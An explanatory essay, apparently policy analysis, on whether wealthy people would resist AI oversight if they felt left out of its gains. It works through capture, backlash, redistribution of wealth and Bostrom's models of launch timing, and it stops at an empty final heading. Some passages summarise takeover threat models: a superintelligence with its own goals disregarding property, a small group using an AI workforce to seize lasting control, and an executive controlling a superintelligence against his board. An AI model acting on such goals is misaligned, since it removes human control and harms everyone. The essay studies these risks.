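# Would the wealthy resist oversight of advanced AI if they felt left out of its benefits?

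## Why might wealthy people resist oversight of advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the work people do. Its most capable form would be superintelligence, which far exceeds people at nearly everything. Oversight means the rules and checks that governments or independent bodies apply to AI developers, such as licences, audits, safety tests, and the power to delay or stop a project. For example, a regulator might keep a new model off the market for six months while outside testers examine it.

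Some people are much better placed than others to wreck rules of this kind. An elite is a person or small group whose wealth or office gives them far more political influence than an ordinary citizen has. One worry about AI governance is that members of the elite who expect AI's benefits to pass them by will fight oversight, and win. The worry breaks down into five premises:

1. Some wealthy actors can obstruct oversight.
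2. Some of them expect to miss out on AI's benefits.
3. That expectation, and not only ordinary profit, moves them to resist.
4. Their resistance raises the chance of a catastrophe.
5. Sharing the benefits would weaken the motive.

Rich people might obstruct oversight, with terrible results, simply because they profit from doing so. In that case the third premise would be false, and offering them a share of AI's benefits would do little good. The claim about motive is therefore most of what makes this worry distinctive. It is also the hardest part to observe, because people who lobby against a rule seldom have to give their real reason.

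The easiest premise to accept is that some wealthy actors can obstruct oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, says the leading AI companies have vast lobbying budgets, close ties to decision-makers, and the technical and legal staff to shape a draft rule and then litigate its meaning. It also cites an April 2025 report in which the US Government Accountability Office noted a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. But the lobbying budgets, ties, and staff belong to companies, so a rich person who controls an AI company can use them, while one whose money is in farmland has to find other means.

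### Left out of what?

Exclusion means expecting to be left out of AI's benefits, which may be wealth, control or time. A family whose fortune is in office buildings expects exclusion from wealth if the profits from automating office work go to the owners of private AI companies it cannot invest in. A billionaire with plenty of AI shares may still expect exclusion from control because he has no say in what the companies build or whom they sell it to. Exclusion from time means not living long enough to enjoy the benefits. If advanced AI would bring treatments for ageing, an 82-year-old founder who hears that a licensing scheme will delay them by ten years may conclude that he will die because of the scheme.

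If they felt left out, the founder would be the most likely to oppose oversight, because it often works by delay. The billionaire would also be fairly likely to oppose it, since a licensing system moves decisions from owners to officials. The family with the office buildings would be much less likely to. Safety testing takes none of their money, and they might welcome anything that slows the companies displacing them. They would have a clear reason to resist only if the rules shut them out of the gains, for instance by licensing three developers and barring outside investors.

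### Where the idea comes from

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change public policy, while trying to stay neutral among moral views, ideologies and "private interests amongst influential actors". They observed that a proposal has no chance of acceptance unless it accommodates the particular preferences of the actor it is meant to persuade.

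Bostrom and colleagues also write in the paper that wealth and power could become more concentrated or change hands altogether, which gives anyone who expects to lose out a reason to want continuity. They add that people who care a great deal about their own survival may judge a path to superintelligence largely by whether it arrives in time to save them. They were describing what good policy would look like and did not predict that such people would fight or sabotage a policy that leaves them out, though that prediction would be a short step from these points.

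In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Bostrom (2025) proposed that AI companies stay open to shareholders worldwide, under government rules. He argues that shares give powerful people a personal reason to uphold the companies' property rights, and offer foreign rivals an alternative to "resentment and overt hostility". A visible stake might also dissuade people from "desperate moves" to enlarge their portion. Bostrom reasons from incentives and offers no measurements, and the dangers he has in mind are mostly nationalisation, sabotage and a reckless race. Shareholders have an interest in keeping the company out of a government's hands, but they could well oppose an auditor who can halt its best product.

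Researchers on power concentration have asked how a small group might use AI to gain control and who could stop it. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought granted that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including some current elites and people at AI companies that fall behind. This suggests that rich people who expect to be excluded might defend checks on AI companies rather than resist them.

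### Profit as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that wealthy people would resist oversight out of self-interest, whether or not they felt left out of AI's benefits. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, concludes that the actors with the most influence over AI development have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. They benefit from the present arrangement, and new rules would burden them.

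If wealthy people resist oversight to protect their profits, the strongest opponents should be those with the largest AI holdings, and giving other people such holdings would create more opponents. If they resist because they feel left out of AI's benefits, opposition should come from powerful people with little stake in AI, and should soften once they have one. Different people could have different motives, in which case the same offer of shares would reduce resistance in some and increase it in others.

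People who feel threatened by AI may also want more regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, lists entrenched groups whose economic interests AI seems likely to challenge, including health care, financial services, lawyers, schools and media companies. A threatened profession can ask the regulator for rules that keep AI out of its work. People left out of AI's benefits would then want more oversight, but to protect their own interests, and it might do nothing for safety.

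### Capture and backlash

Discussions of elite influence often fail to distinguish capture, in which powerful people take over the rules from inside, from backlash, in which they fight the rules from outside. The two dangers call for different responses.

Elite capture occurs when a small, powerful group takes the benefits or control of something meant for everyone. For example, a village's largest landowner might have a government-funded irrigation canal dug past his own fields. The term is common in development economics. *Understanding Elite Capture*, from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, describes elites who skim resources intended for people at the bottom and set policies to protect their own interests.

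Regulatory capture is elite capture of a regulator or a rule. According to *Brainrot* (2026), it occurs when regulators advance the interests of the industry they should be regulating, or of another special interest, instead of the public's. For example, an AI safety agency would be captured if it let the largest developer write the test its own models must pass. Capture can happen without bribery, because regulators of a complex industry need detailed knowledge of it. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that this knowledge is scattered across the industry and becomes outdated as the industry evolves. An understaffed agency may end up relying on the companies to explain their own products.

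Backlash is organised resistance by people who believe that a change will reduce their wealth, power or standing. For example, an investor might pay for a campaign to repeal a new AI licensing law. Scholars define the term differently. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, on the podcast Trending Globally, called backlash "a sharp adverse reaction in politics", and he included widely noticed resistance by organised groups. Mansbridge and Shames, in *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, would limit the word to acts of coercive power and exclude genuine persuasion. Zürn and Alter (2020), in *Conceptualising backlash politics*, use a stricter definition, under which a movement must aim to restore an earlier social condition, adopt extraordinary goals and tactics, and enter mainstream public debate.

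Much of what people fear from excluded elites would fail that stricter test. Quiet lobbying never reaches mainstream debate, and a billionaire demanding a share of AI's gains isn't trying to restore the past. The broader sense fits the worry better, provided it excludes persuasion, as Mansbridge and Shames do. A rich critic who persuades the public by showing that a licensing law is badly drafted is taking part in ordinary politics.

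Capture is often harder to notice than backlash. A captured agency can keep its staff, forms and published audits while protecting nobody, whereas after a successful backlash the law has visibly been repealed or lost its funding. The remedies can also conflict, because involving powerful people in designing the rules may calm a backlash but also make it easier for them to capture the rules.

### How weaker oversight could end in catastrophe

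One reason wealthy people might resist oversight is a race between AI developers. Bostrom and colleagues describe developers who, each hoping to reach superintelligence first, spend less on safety research and become less willing to accept delays for installing and testing methods of control. Oversight can stop this by making every developer wait equally, so that none falls behind by being careful. If one well-connected developer gets an exemption, its competitors have a reason to demand the same, and somebody may release a system that nobody can control.

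In the other route, a small group gains lasting control without any AI malfunction. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar noted that launching a coup or running a giant company has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. A group with a large enough AI workforce could do without those people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that companies might buy up strategic land and minerals before others see their importance, or use a temporary period of influence to shape national and international regulation so that their power lasts. Oversight could catch such moves early, unless the group has already captured the overseers.

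Neither route is automatic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Some forms of oversight might even make concentration worse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay, a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard warns that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted parties may reduce misuse while placing the technology in very few hands. Resisting such a rule could lower the risk of lasting control by a few. Elite resistance therefore raises the chance of catastrophe only when the rules being resisted would have reduced the danger.

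Expert opinion gives some idea of how seriously to take the danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights and democracy on a comparable scale.

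Power centralisation ranked fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, against 3.49 for each of the three risks above it. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from it by 2030 at 18.0% (confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 11% with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures. The estimate for competition between developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%, which may mean that the panel thought racing was easier to fix. When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

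These figures are expert opinions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge their weaknesses. People who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The category is also broad, since it combines concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, and a $100 billion loss is much less serious than permanent rule by a few. The experts did not estimate how many wealthy people expect to be excluded from AI's benefits or what those people would do about it. Saeri and colleagues do argue that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker regulation, but the motive there is profit rather than a sense of exclusion.

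One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the entities developing AI are often the ones best placed to capture its benefits. Hadshar told Qureshi that enormous returns to capital could make many current elites materially better off and so less inclined to resist a small group's takeover. So although spreading AI's benefits seems the natural remedy, a payment large enough to end wealthy people's opposition to oversight might also end their opposition to a takeover.

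## What wealth and power could the rich lose?

Advanced AI could make rich people poorer, or it could make them richer but lower their standing. Bostrom and colleagues describe two changes that a transition to superintelligence could bring. The first is concentration, in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal. At the extreme, one person, organisation or country would own and control everything. The second is permutation, in which people's present rank becomes a worse guide to their future rank. At the extreme, people who are rich today would be no more likely than anyone else to be rich afterwards.

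Suppose the hundred richest families in a country own a fifth of its wealth. If their share grows to nine-tenths and their ranking stays the same, wealth has become more concentrated without any permutation. If each family instead swaps fortunes with a shopkeeper, the country is as unequal as before, but the hundred families have lost nearly all their wealth.

Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme versions of these changes are more likely during a machine intelligence revolution than in ordinary times, not that either change is likely. The world is far from the extreme now. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%.

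### Four ways AI could reshuffle fortunes

If AI replaces labour, income could move from workers to the owners of the machines. That would increase inequality, because income from investments is less evenly spread than wages. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why accumulating capital hasn't already had this effect. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so adding hammers lowers the return on each one and raises the value of hands. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding robots and hammers together, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

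Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

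The other three causes that Bostrom and colleagues give are less favorable to rich people as a group. The first developer to reach superintelligence might gain an advantage large enough to decide the whole future, including what happens to everyone else's property. Rapid technological change could also make fortunes turn over faster, as some people make lucky bets and others' skills, investments and business models lose value.

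Finally, rulers may stop needing other elites. Automated security and surveillance would let a government manage with fewer of the officers, officials and bankers it has to keep content today, and those in government could keep more of the country's output for themselves. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on what happens when powerful actors no longer need people, describes an ancient parallel. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots had bronze weapons. Iron was cheaper and armed whole infantries, which spread power and wealth more widely. AI might reverse that change and let rulers ignore many of the people they now need, including many millionaires.

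Bostrom and colleagues recommend continuity to anyone who dislikes such shifts in wealth and power. They mean a path to superintelligence that keeps order and stable institutions, so that people can agree on safety nets before anyone knows who will win. The path should also avoid concentrating wealth and power, or changing who holds them, more than necessary. A rich person might object only to changes in who holds them, since people who end up at the top would welcome concentration.

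How much the rich have to fear from permutation depends on how it works. It may resemble a lottery in which people hold tickets in proportion to their wealth. Each person's expected wealth then stays the same, and a cautious person can reduce the risk by spreading investments. Or it may resemble a draw in which each person picks a name from an urn and takes over that person's fortune. Suppose two people have $99 million and $1 million, and each has an even chance of ending up with either fortune. Each can expect $50 million on average, so the richer person's expected wealth falls by $49 million and the poorer person's rises by the same amount. A revolution that overturns property rights would be closer to the urn, and no choice of investments protects against it.

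### Richer, but lower in rank

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger, and total private wealth grows tenfold with it.

| Fortune | Wealth before | Wealth after | Share of all wealth | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early shareholder in a private AI company | $100 million | $100 billion | 100 times larger | From 60,000th to 300th |
| Holder of an index fund of public shares | $1 billion | $8 billion | One-fifth smaller | From 3,000th to 12,000th |
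| Owner of a payroll company that AI makes obsolete | $2 billion | $100 million | 200 times smaller | From 1,500th to 900,000th |

The payroll owner has lost 95% of her fortune. The index-fund holder is eight times richer, but 9,000 people have overtaken him, most of them early employees and backers of AI companies. His fund missed part of the growth because it couldn't buy those companies while they were private. Even if it had owned a share of everything, he would have $10 billion, the same share of world wealth as before, and the AI shareholder would still have overtaken him.

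A rich man whose wealth has grown eightfold may not mind falling behind the new AI fortunes, because he can buy far more of almost anything that AI makes cheaper. But for things that stay scarce, his wealth relative to other people's matters. If people with new AI fortunes bid up the price of a Manhattan penthouse twentyfold, he can afford less of one than before. Political influence is partly scarce in the same way, because a senator has limited time for donors and the largest donors tend to get it.

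### Why spreading investments may not protect a fortune

Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles to diversifying. Outsiders can't buy some assets, such as secretive start-ups and many private companies, and other assets are expensive to find. A firm or country may be too heavily committed to one industry to change course quickly. By the time investors recognise a valuable new kind of asset, much of its growth may be over. Some people will stake everything on one risky technology. Most will presumably fail, but one who succeeds could end up richer than even a perfectly diversified investor.

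Private companies are becoming a larger part of the problem. Trammell and Patel report that these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. One reason is that more of a company's value lies in its technology, which outsiders find hard to assess and which loses value if the company publishes the details. Trammell and Patel point out that an American's retirement account could not hold shares in Elon Musk's xAI directly, though the sultan of Oman could hold them.

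Private markets are much more open to the rich than to everyone else. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (2025) found that wealthy Americans' share of early-stage company financing tripled between 2004 and 2022. Being left out of private AI companies is therefore a bigger worry for a dentist with savings than for a billionaire, whose difficulty is getting into the particular company that wins.

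Publicly traded AI shares could give investors some protection against AI reducing their income, as Chen (2026) models in *Hedging the Singularity*. (Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything in the paper except the preface.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical investor's share of it, so that investor consumes 25% less. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Investors would pay about twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends because those dollars arrive when they need them most. However, the typical investor in the model loses mostly wages, so someone who already lives off investments has less to insure.

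An investor might also own the wrong assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that the most productive capital after a leap in AI may take new forms, such as AI systems, computing power, or things nobody can predict yet. Owning most of today's capital would not guarantee a share of these. It might even be a handicap, because switching is costly and outsiders would find the new economy hard to understand.

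Nobody has a much better plan than diversifying. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander recalls that the computing revolution didn't enrich IBM and the internet didn't enrich Yahoo. He concludes that picking AI shares is more dangerous than buying index funds, because the whole economy may grow so much that it would be silly to risk missing out. That seems right for absolute wealth, provided shareholders keep their shares.

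### The case that capital will matter more

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, has made the best-known argument that people who already own capital will do well. Laine begins with a limit on what money can do today. Factories are easy to buy, but exceptional people are hard to hire because they are rare, hard for a non-expert to recognise, and often more attached to their work than to pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX beat it decisively.

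AI that can replace all labour would remove this limit. A developer can copy an AI system that does the work of a star researcher, and everyone who can pay for the computing power can use it. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever. An investor could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding a human founder. People without money would lose their main way of rising, which is to be unusually good at something. Laine worries mainly that ordinary people would lose their leverage and society would stop changing. Much of this would benefit someone who is already rich and owns the right kind of capital.

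If this were right, Alexander writes, everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay roughly fixed even while the economy grew enormously. Trammell and Patel expect it to become more unequal still, because the richest tend to save more and can buy investments that are closed to others. They think nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was wealthiest at the transition and their heirs, or at least to the most patient savers and best investors among them.

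The argument seems to contradict the prediction of faster turnover, but the two may apply at different times. Fortunes could change hands quickly while AI is taking over the work, and hardly at all afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this, noting that capital is easier to keep or leave to one's children than talent and skill. A fall in rank would then be much worse than it is today. A family that loses its fortune now can hope that a clever grandchild will earn another. In Laine's world, the grandchild would have no skills anyone would pay for, so the payroll owner and her descendants might stay at around 900,000th permanently.

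### When ownership fails

These predictions depend on owners keeping what they own. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. For a rich person, the most important of these is that property will remain secure.

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that AI shares will one day be worth whole star systems. It describes property rights as entries in government databases that last only as long as someone can enforce them. The Aztecs were rich and poorly armed, so the Spanish took their gold. A superintelligence with its own goals would have no more reason to respect a share certificate. Nor would a chief executive who personally controlled a superintelligence have reason to respect the board's legal right to remove him.

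Alexander agreed in the comments that nobody would own anything if AI turned against people, but thought property could well survive otherwise. He argued that AI systems would probably follow their developers' published rules. A chief executive would have to get past his safety staff, the shareholders and the government to make those rules serve his own interests. Many of the people making decisions would also be rich and want to keep the existing order.

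Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers another reason for optimism, which is that people avoid seizing property, even when it would be easy, because they fear being next. But this fear restrains only those whose own property could be seized. It would work well among a dozen companies and governments of similar strength, but hardly at all on one that became stronger than the rest combined. Whether the rich keep their property may therefore depend mostly on whether AI power stays divided.

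A government might also take particular assets well before that point. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the White House draws up plans to take data centres from companies that are behind in the AI race and give them to the leader. This would raise the leader's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Even an investor in the second-best AI company would lose out.

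Heavy taxation is a milder possibility, and perhaps a more probable one. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene, and suggests that voters who tolerate large fortunes for the sake of economic growth may feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Trammell and Patel agree that the case for taxing capital would become stronger, since there would be no human effort left to reward, but they doubt that one country could do it alone. If owners send all new money abroad and investments return 5% a year, a low-tax country would hold twice as much of their capital as a high-tax one in about a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year.

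Even a severe tax might leave the people who pay it better off than they are now. Someone whose fortune grows tenfold and who then pays half of it in tax still has five times as much as before. The owner of the payroll company, which failed before there was anything to tax, is far worse off.

### Keeping the money and losing the say

Shares can be designed to give their owners no control over the company. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that shares can be voting or non-voting, and the owner of a non-voting share gets only the dividends.

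Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, provided a real example when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Public buyers get one vote per share, but according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei and six other people will hold 50.1% of the voting power. A billionaire could invest her whole fortune in Anthropic, profit from its growth, and still be outvoted whenever those seven agree.

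Founders of media and technology companies have long kept control in this way, and their shareholders have mostly tolerated it. Such control would matter more if a few AI companies came to run much of the economy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which these companies absorb large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics, and can harm a firm they dislike by cutting off its access to essential systems. A shipping magnate might keep all his ships and still need an AI company's permission to run them profitably. Carvalho presents the scenario as an extreme possibility and notes that it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models. If they can catch up cheaply, the magnate can switch to another supplier.

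Rich people could also lose influence over governments. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, billionaires become trillionaires, but they all rank below a small committee that controls the most capable AI systems and includes the president and several allies. Almost all government revenue comes from the AI companies. A government funded this way would have less reason to worry about what other wealthy taxpayers want or whether they might leave.

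Laine's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because money that can buy unlimited expert labour should also buy better lobbying and cleverer lawyers. But lobbying only works on officials who need something. Wealth would probably still buy influence where elections are competitive and several AI companies sell their services, but much less where a small group controls both the government and the AI systems.

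Foreign investors are in the weakest position. A rich Brazilian with shares in an American AI company can't vote in American elections. In Carvalho's extreme scenario, the leading companies would also become part of the security state, mainly in the United States and China. Investing at home may not help much, because Trammell and Patel expect poorer countries to stop catching up once their main advantage, underused labour, loses its value.

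Nobody has measured what each group would gain or lose, so the entries in the table below are inferences from these arguments. The table leaves out years of life, which depend more on a person's age than on their investments.

| Group | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI founders and early shareholders | The largest new fortunes; for founders with enough votes, control of the companies too | Everything, if a rival gains a decisive lead or the government takes over the company |
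| Other owners of capital | Much greater absolute wealth, as income moves from wages to capital | Rank, influence over AI companies and governments, and part of their gains to tax |
| Owners of firms that AI displaces | Cheaper goods and better medicine; a share of the growth if they sell early and reinvest | Most of their fortune and local standing, with little chance of earning it back |
| Political insiders | Control of AI systems, and less need to please donors, officials or voters | Their position, if a smaller group pushes them out or AI companies become stronger than the state |
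| Foreign investors | Returns on AI shares, where they are allowed to buy them | Access to the best investments, and property that they have no vote to defend |

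## Would people who may die first accept delay?

Old, wealthy people may feel excluded by a pause in AI development, even if it applies equally to everyone and costs them no money, because they can't buy treatments for ageing that don't exist yet.

Some heads of AI companies expect these treatments soon. Dario Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that curing most human disease will be possible in about five to ten years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. The 82-year-old founder who feared a ten-year licensing delay can expect to live roughly eight more years, so if he believes these forecasts, even a much shorter delay could matter to him.

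### The basic gamble

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people alive today will live. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

His simplest model offers two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

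(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The model gives no weight to future generations and leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. It also assumes that everyone gets the medicine and that people value their thousandth year of life as much as their next year. Replying to critics online, Bostrom said the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable.

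### Why age matters more for delay

A person's age makes little difference to the basic gamble, because even 60 years is short compared with 1,400. Someone with 60 years left gains from launching at any risk below 95.7%, and someone with eight years left gains at any risk below 99.4%.

Age matters much more when the choice is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research steadily reduces the risk of catastrophe, but people keep dying while they wait. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

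(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe is falling. Bostrom applies this to an average person with 40 years left. The table below applies the same formula to other people as well, supposing that a launch today would carry a 50% risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

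| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95.7% | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 8 | 99.4% | None | 50% |

These figures are rough because the formula treats each person's risk of death as constant, when it rises with age. But they show how people who agree about the facts and all want superintelligence eventually could disagree by more than a decade about when to launch it.

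A simpler calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows the cost of waiting one more year. Suppose someone cares only about living to see a successful launch. Let *p* be the present risk of catastrophe and *m* the person's chance of dying during the year. Launching now gives them a 1 − *p* chance of success. If they wait, they must first survive the year and then survive the launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than

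*m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*).

If the present risk is 20%, a year's delay must cut it by about 4.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, roughly the chance at age 80. For someone with a 0.2% chance, roughly that at age 40, a cut of 0.16 points is enough. A year of safety testing that reduced the risk from 20% to 18% would therefore be worthwhile for the 40-year-old but not for the 80-year-old.

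Longer delays are worse for old people. Someone with a 5% yearly risk of death has a 60% chance of surviving ten years, while launching immediately offers an 80% chance of success. A ten-year licensing delay would leave this person worse off even if it made AI perfectly safe, but a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of failure by slightly more than two percentage points. An old person thinking only of survival could therefore accept a short safety test and still oppose a long moratorium.

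### What the fuller models recommend

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so one version of Bostrom's model values extra years less as a life gets longer, which favours waiting. Another version discounts future years by 3% annually, which also favours waiting unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that people are impatient for it to begin. In most cases, the best delay is still a few years at most. Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is very high and safety work takes decades but progresses fast enough to be worth waiting for.

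The more elaborate models separate the years before anyone can build an advanced AI system from the period between building it and fully releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before full deployment, often for some months or a few years. In a version with repeated safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails.

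So even people who care only about their own survival would have reason to support some oversight, provided the delay came late and was short. But they may doubt it would stay short. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that campaigning for a pause could lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

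He also describes the opposite danger. If the people who control deployment are fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades. By then, another fairly young and healthy group may be in charge and have its own reasons to wait.

### Children, future people and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people already alive, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make the distant future a central concern of ethics. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers will draw.

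Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Other critics, writing online, similarly argue that people want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue after them, which a count of their own years leaves out.

One of these critics points to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people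 by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

The results change considerably if people care even a little about the future. Another critic supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. For the average person in the table, this would lengthen the acceptable delay from 9.4 years to about 20 and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

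Häggström's other main complaint is about consent. He thinks requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but developers should have the support of a solid majority of humanity before they build superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest here, since a heart patient risks only his own life, while an 82-year-old who gets a safety rule repealed also risks the life of a ten-year-old, who had much more to gain from waiting.

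Bostrom told critics online that his focus on existing people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered, though it may be one part of a sensible view. He also said that working out what serves various interests is a separate matter from who should decide. His paper notes that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and that the two roughly cancel out. But if old people have most of the influence, their concern for their grandchildren would count for more.

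These objections are reasons for others not to accept the gamble on a rich person's behalf, but he might still accept it himself. A few influential people who disregard future generations could be enough to obstruct a rule.

### Is fear of dying a real motive?

Public statements about AI and death are mostly about other people's lives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI will cause deaths it could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He may have been motivated by a fear of dying, sincere concern for the sick, or a wish to protect his investments.

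Amodei has a more personal reason for urgency. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% three or four years later. Amodei said he gets very angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. Yet he has since called for a slowdown, so losing a parent shortly before treatment improved doesn't necessarily lead someone to oppose delay.

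In the August 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei rejected a pause as impossible but said he didn't want to take "idle chances" with dangers that could threaten civilisation. He said slowing down was difficult partly because of geopolitical rivals and partly because of "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". The domestic opposition he described came from people with money at stake, and he didn't mention anyone's fear of dying.

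The people who run the leading AI companies are also probably too young for fear of dying to be their main motive. Sam Altman is 41, Amodei is 43, Hassabis is 50 and Elon Musk is 55. All of them can expect decades more life, so by the calculation above they would lose little from a year's delay. Money and power better explain any hurry on their part. The motive is more plausible among investors and politicians in their seventies and eighties, but funding anti-ageing research shows only that a person wants to live longer, not that they would oppose a safety test to do so.

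Old people seem to value the time they have left. To counter the idea that life beyond 70 adds little, Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. But people this reluctant to shorten their lives might also refuse a 20% chance of dying immediately, whatever the reward.

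Some people may hide that they oppose delay because they fear dying first. One online essayist admitted wanting AI developers to take just enough risk for superintelligence to arrive before he and those close to him die. He had found almost nobody else who would discuss this view, and met suspicion or hostility when he raised it in person. He wondered whether many people hold it secretly. If they do, their public arguments will reveal little about their motives, because "people are dying" sounds much better than "I am dying" or "I want to control this technology". A rich opponent of delay could make a respectable case by citing Bostrom's argument that the sick and the poor should also want an earlier launch, whatever his own reasons.

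What investors do might be better evidence of their motives than the arguments they make. If fear of dying matters, older investors should oppose delay more strongly than younger ones with similar AI holdings. They should also object much less to rules that wouldn't delay new medicine, such as a duty to report accidents. No published study seems to make this comparison. For now, fear of dying is a reasonable guess about some people's motives, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the profit motive.

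### Could brain preservation make waiting cheaper?

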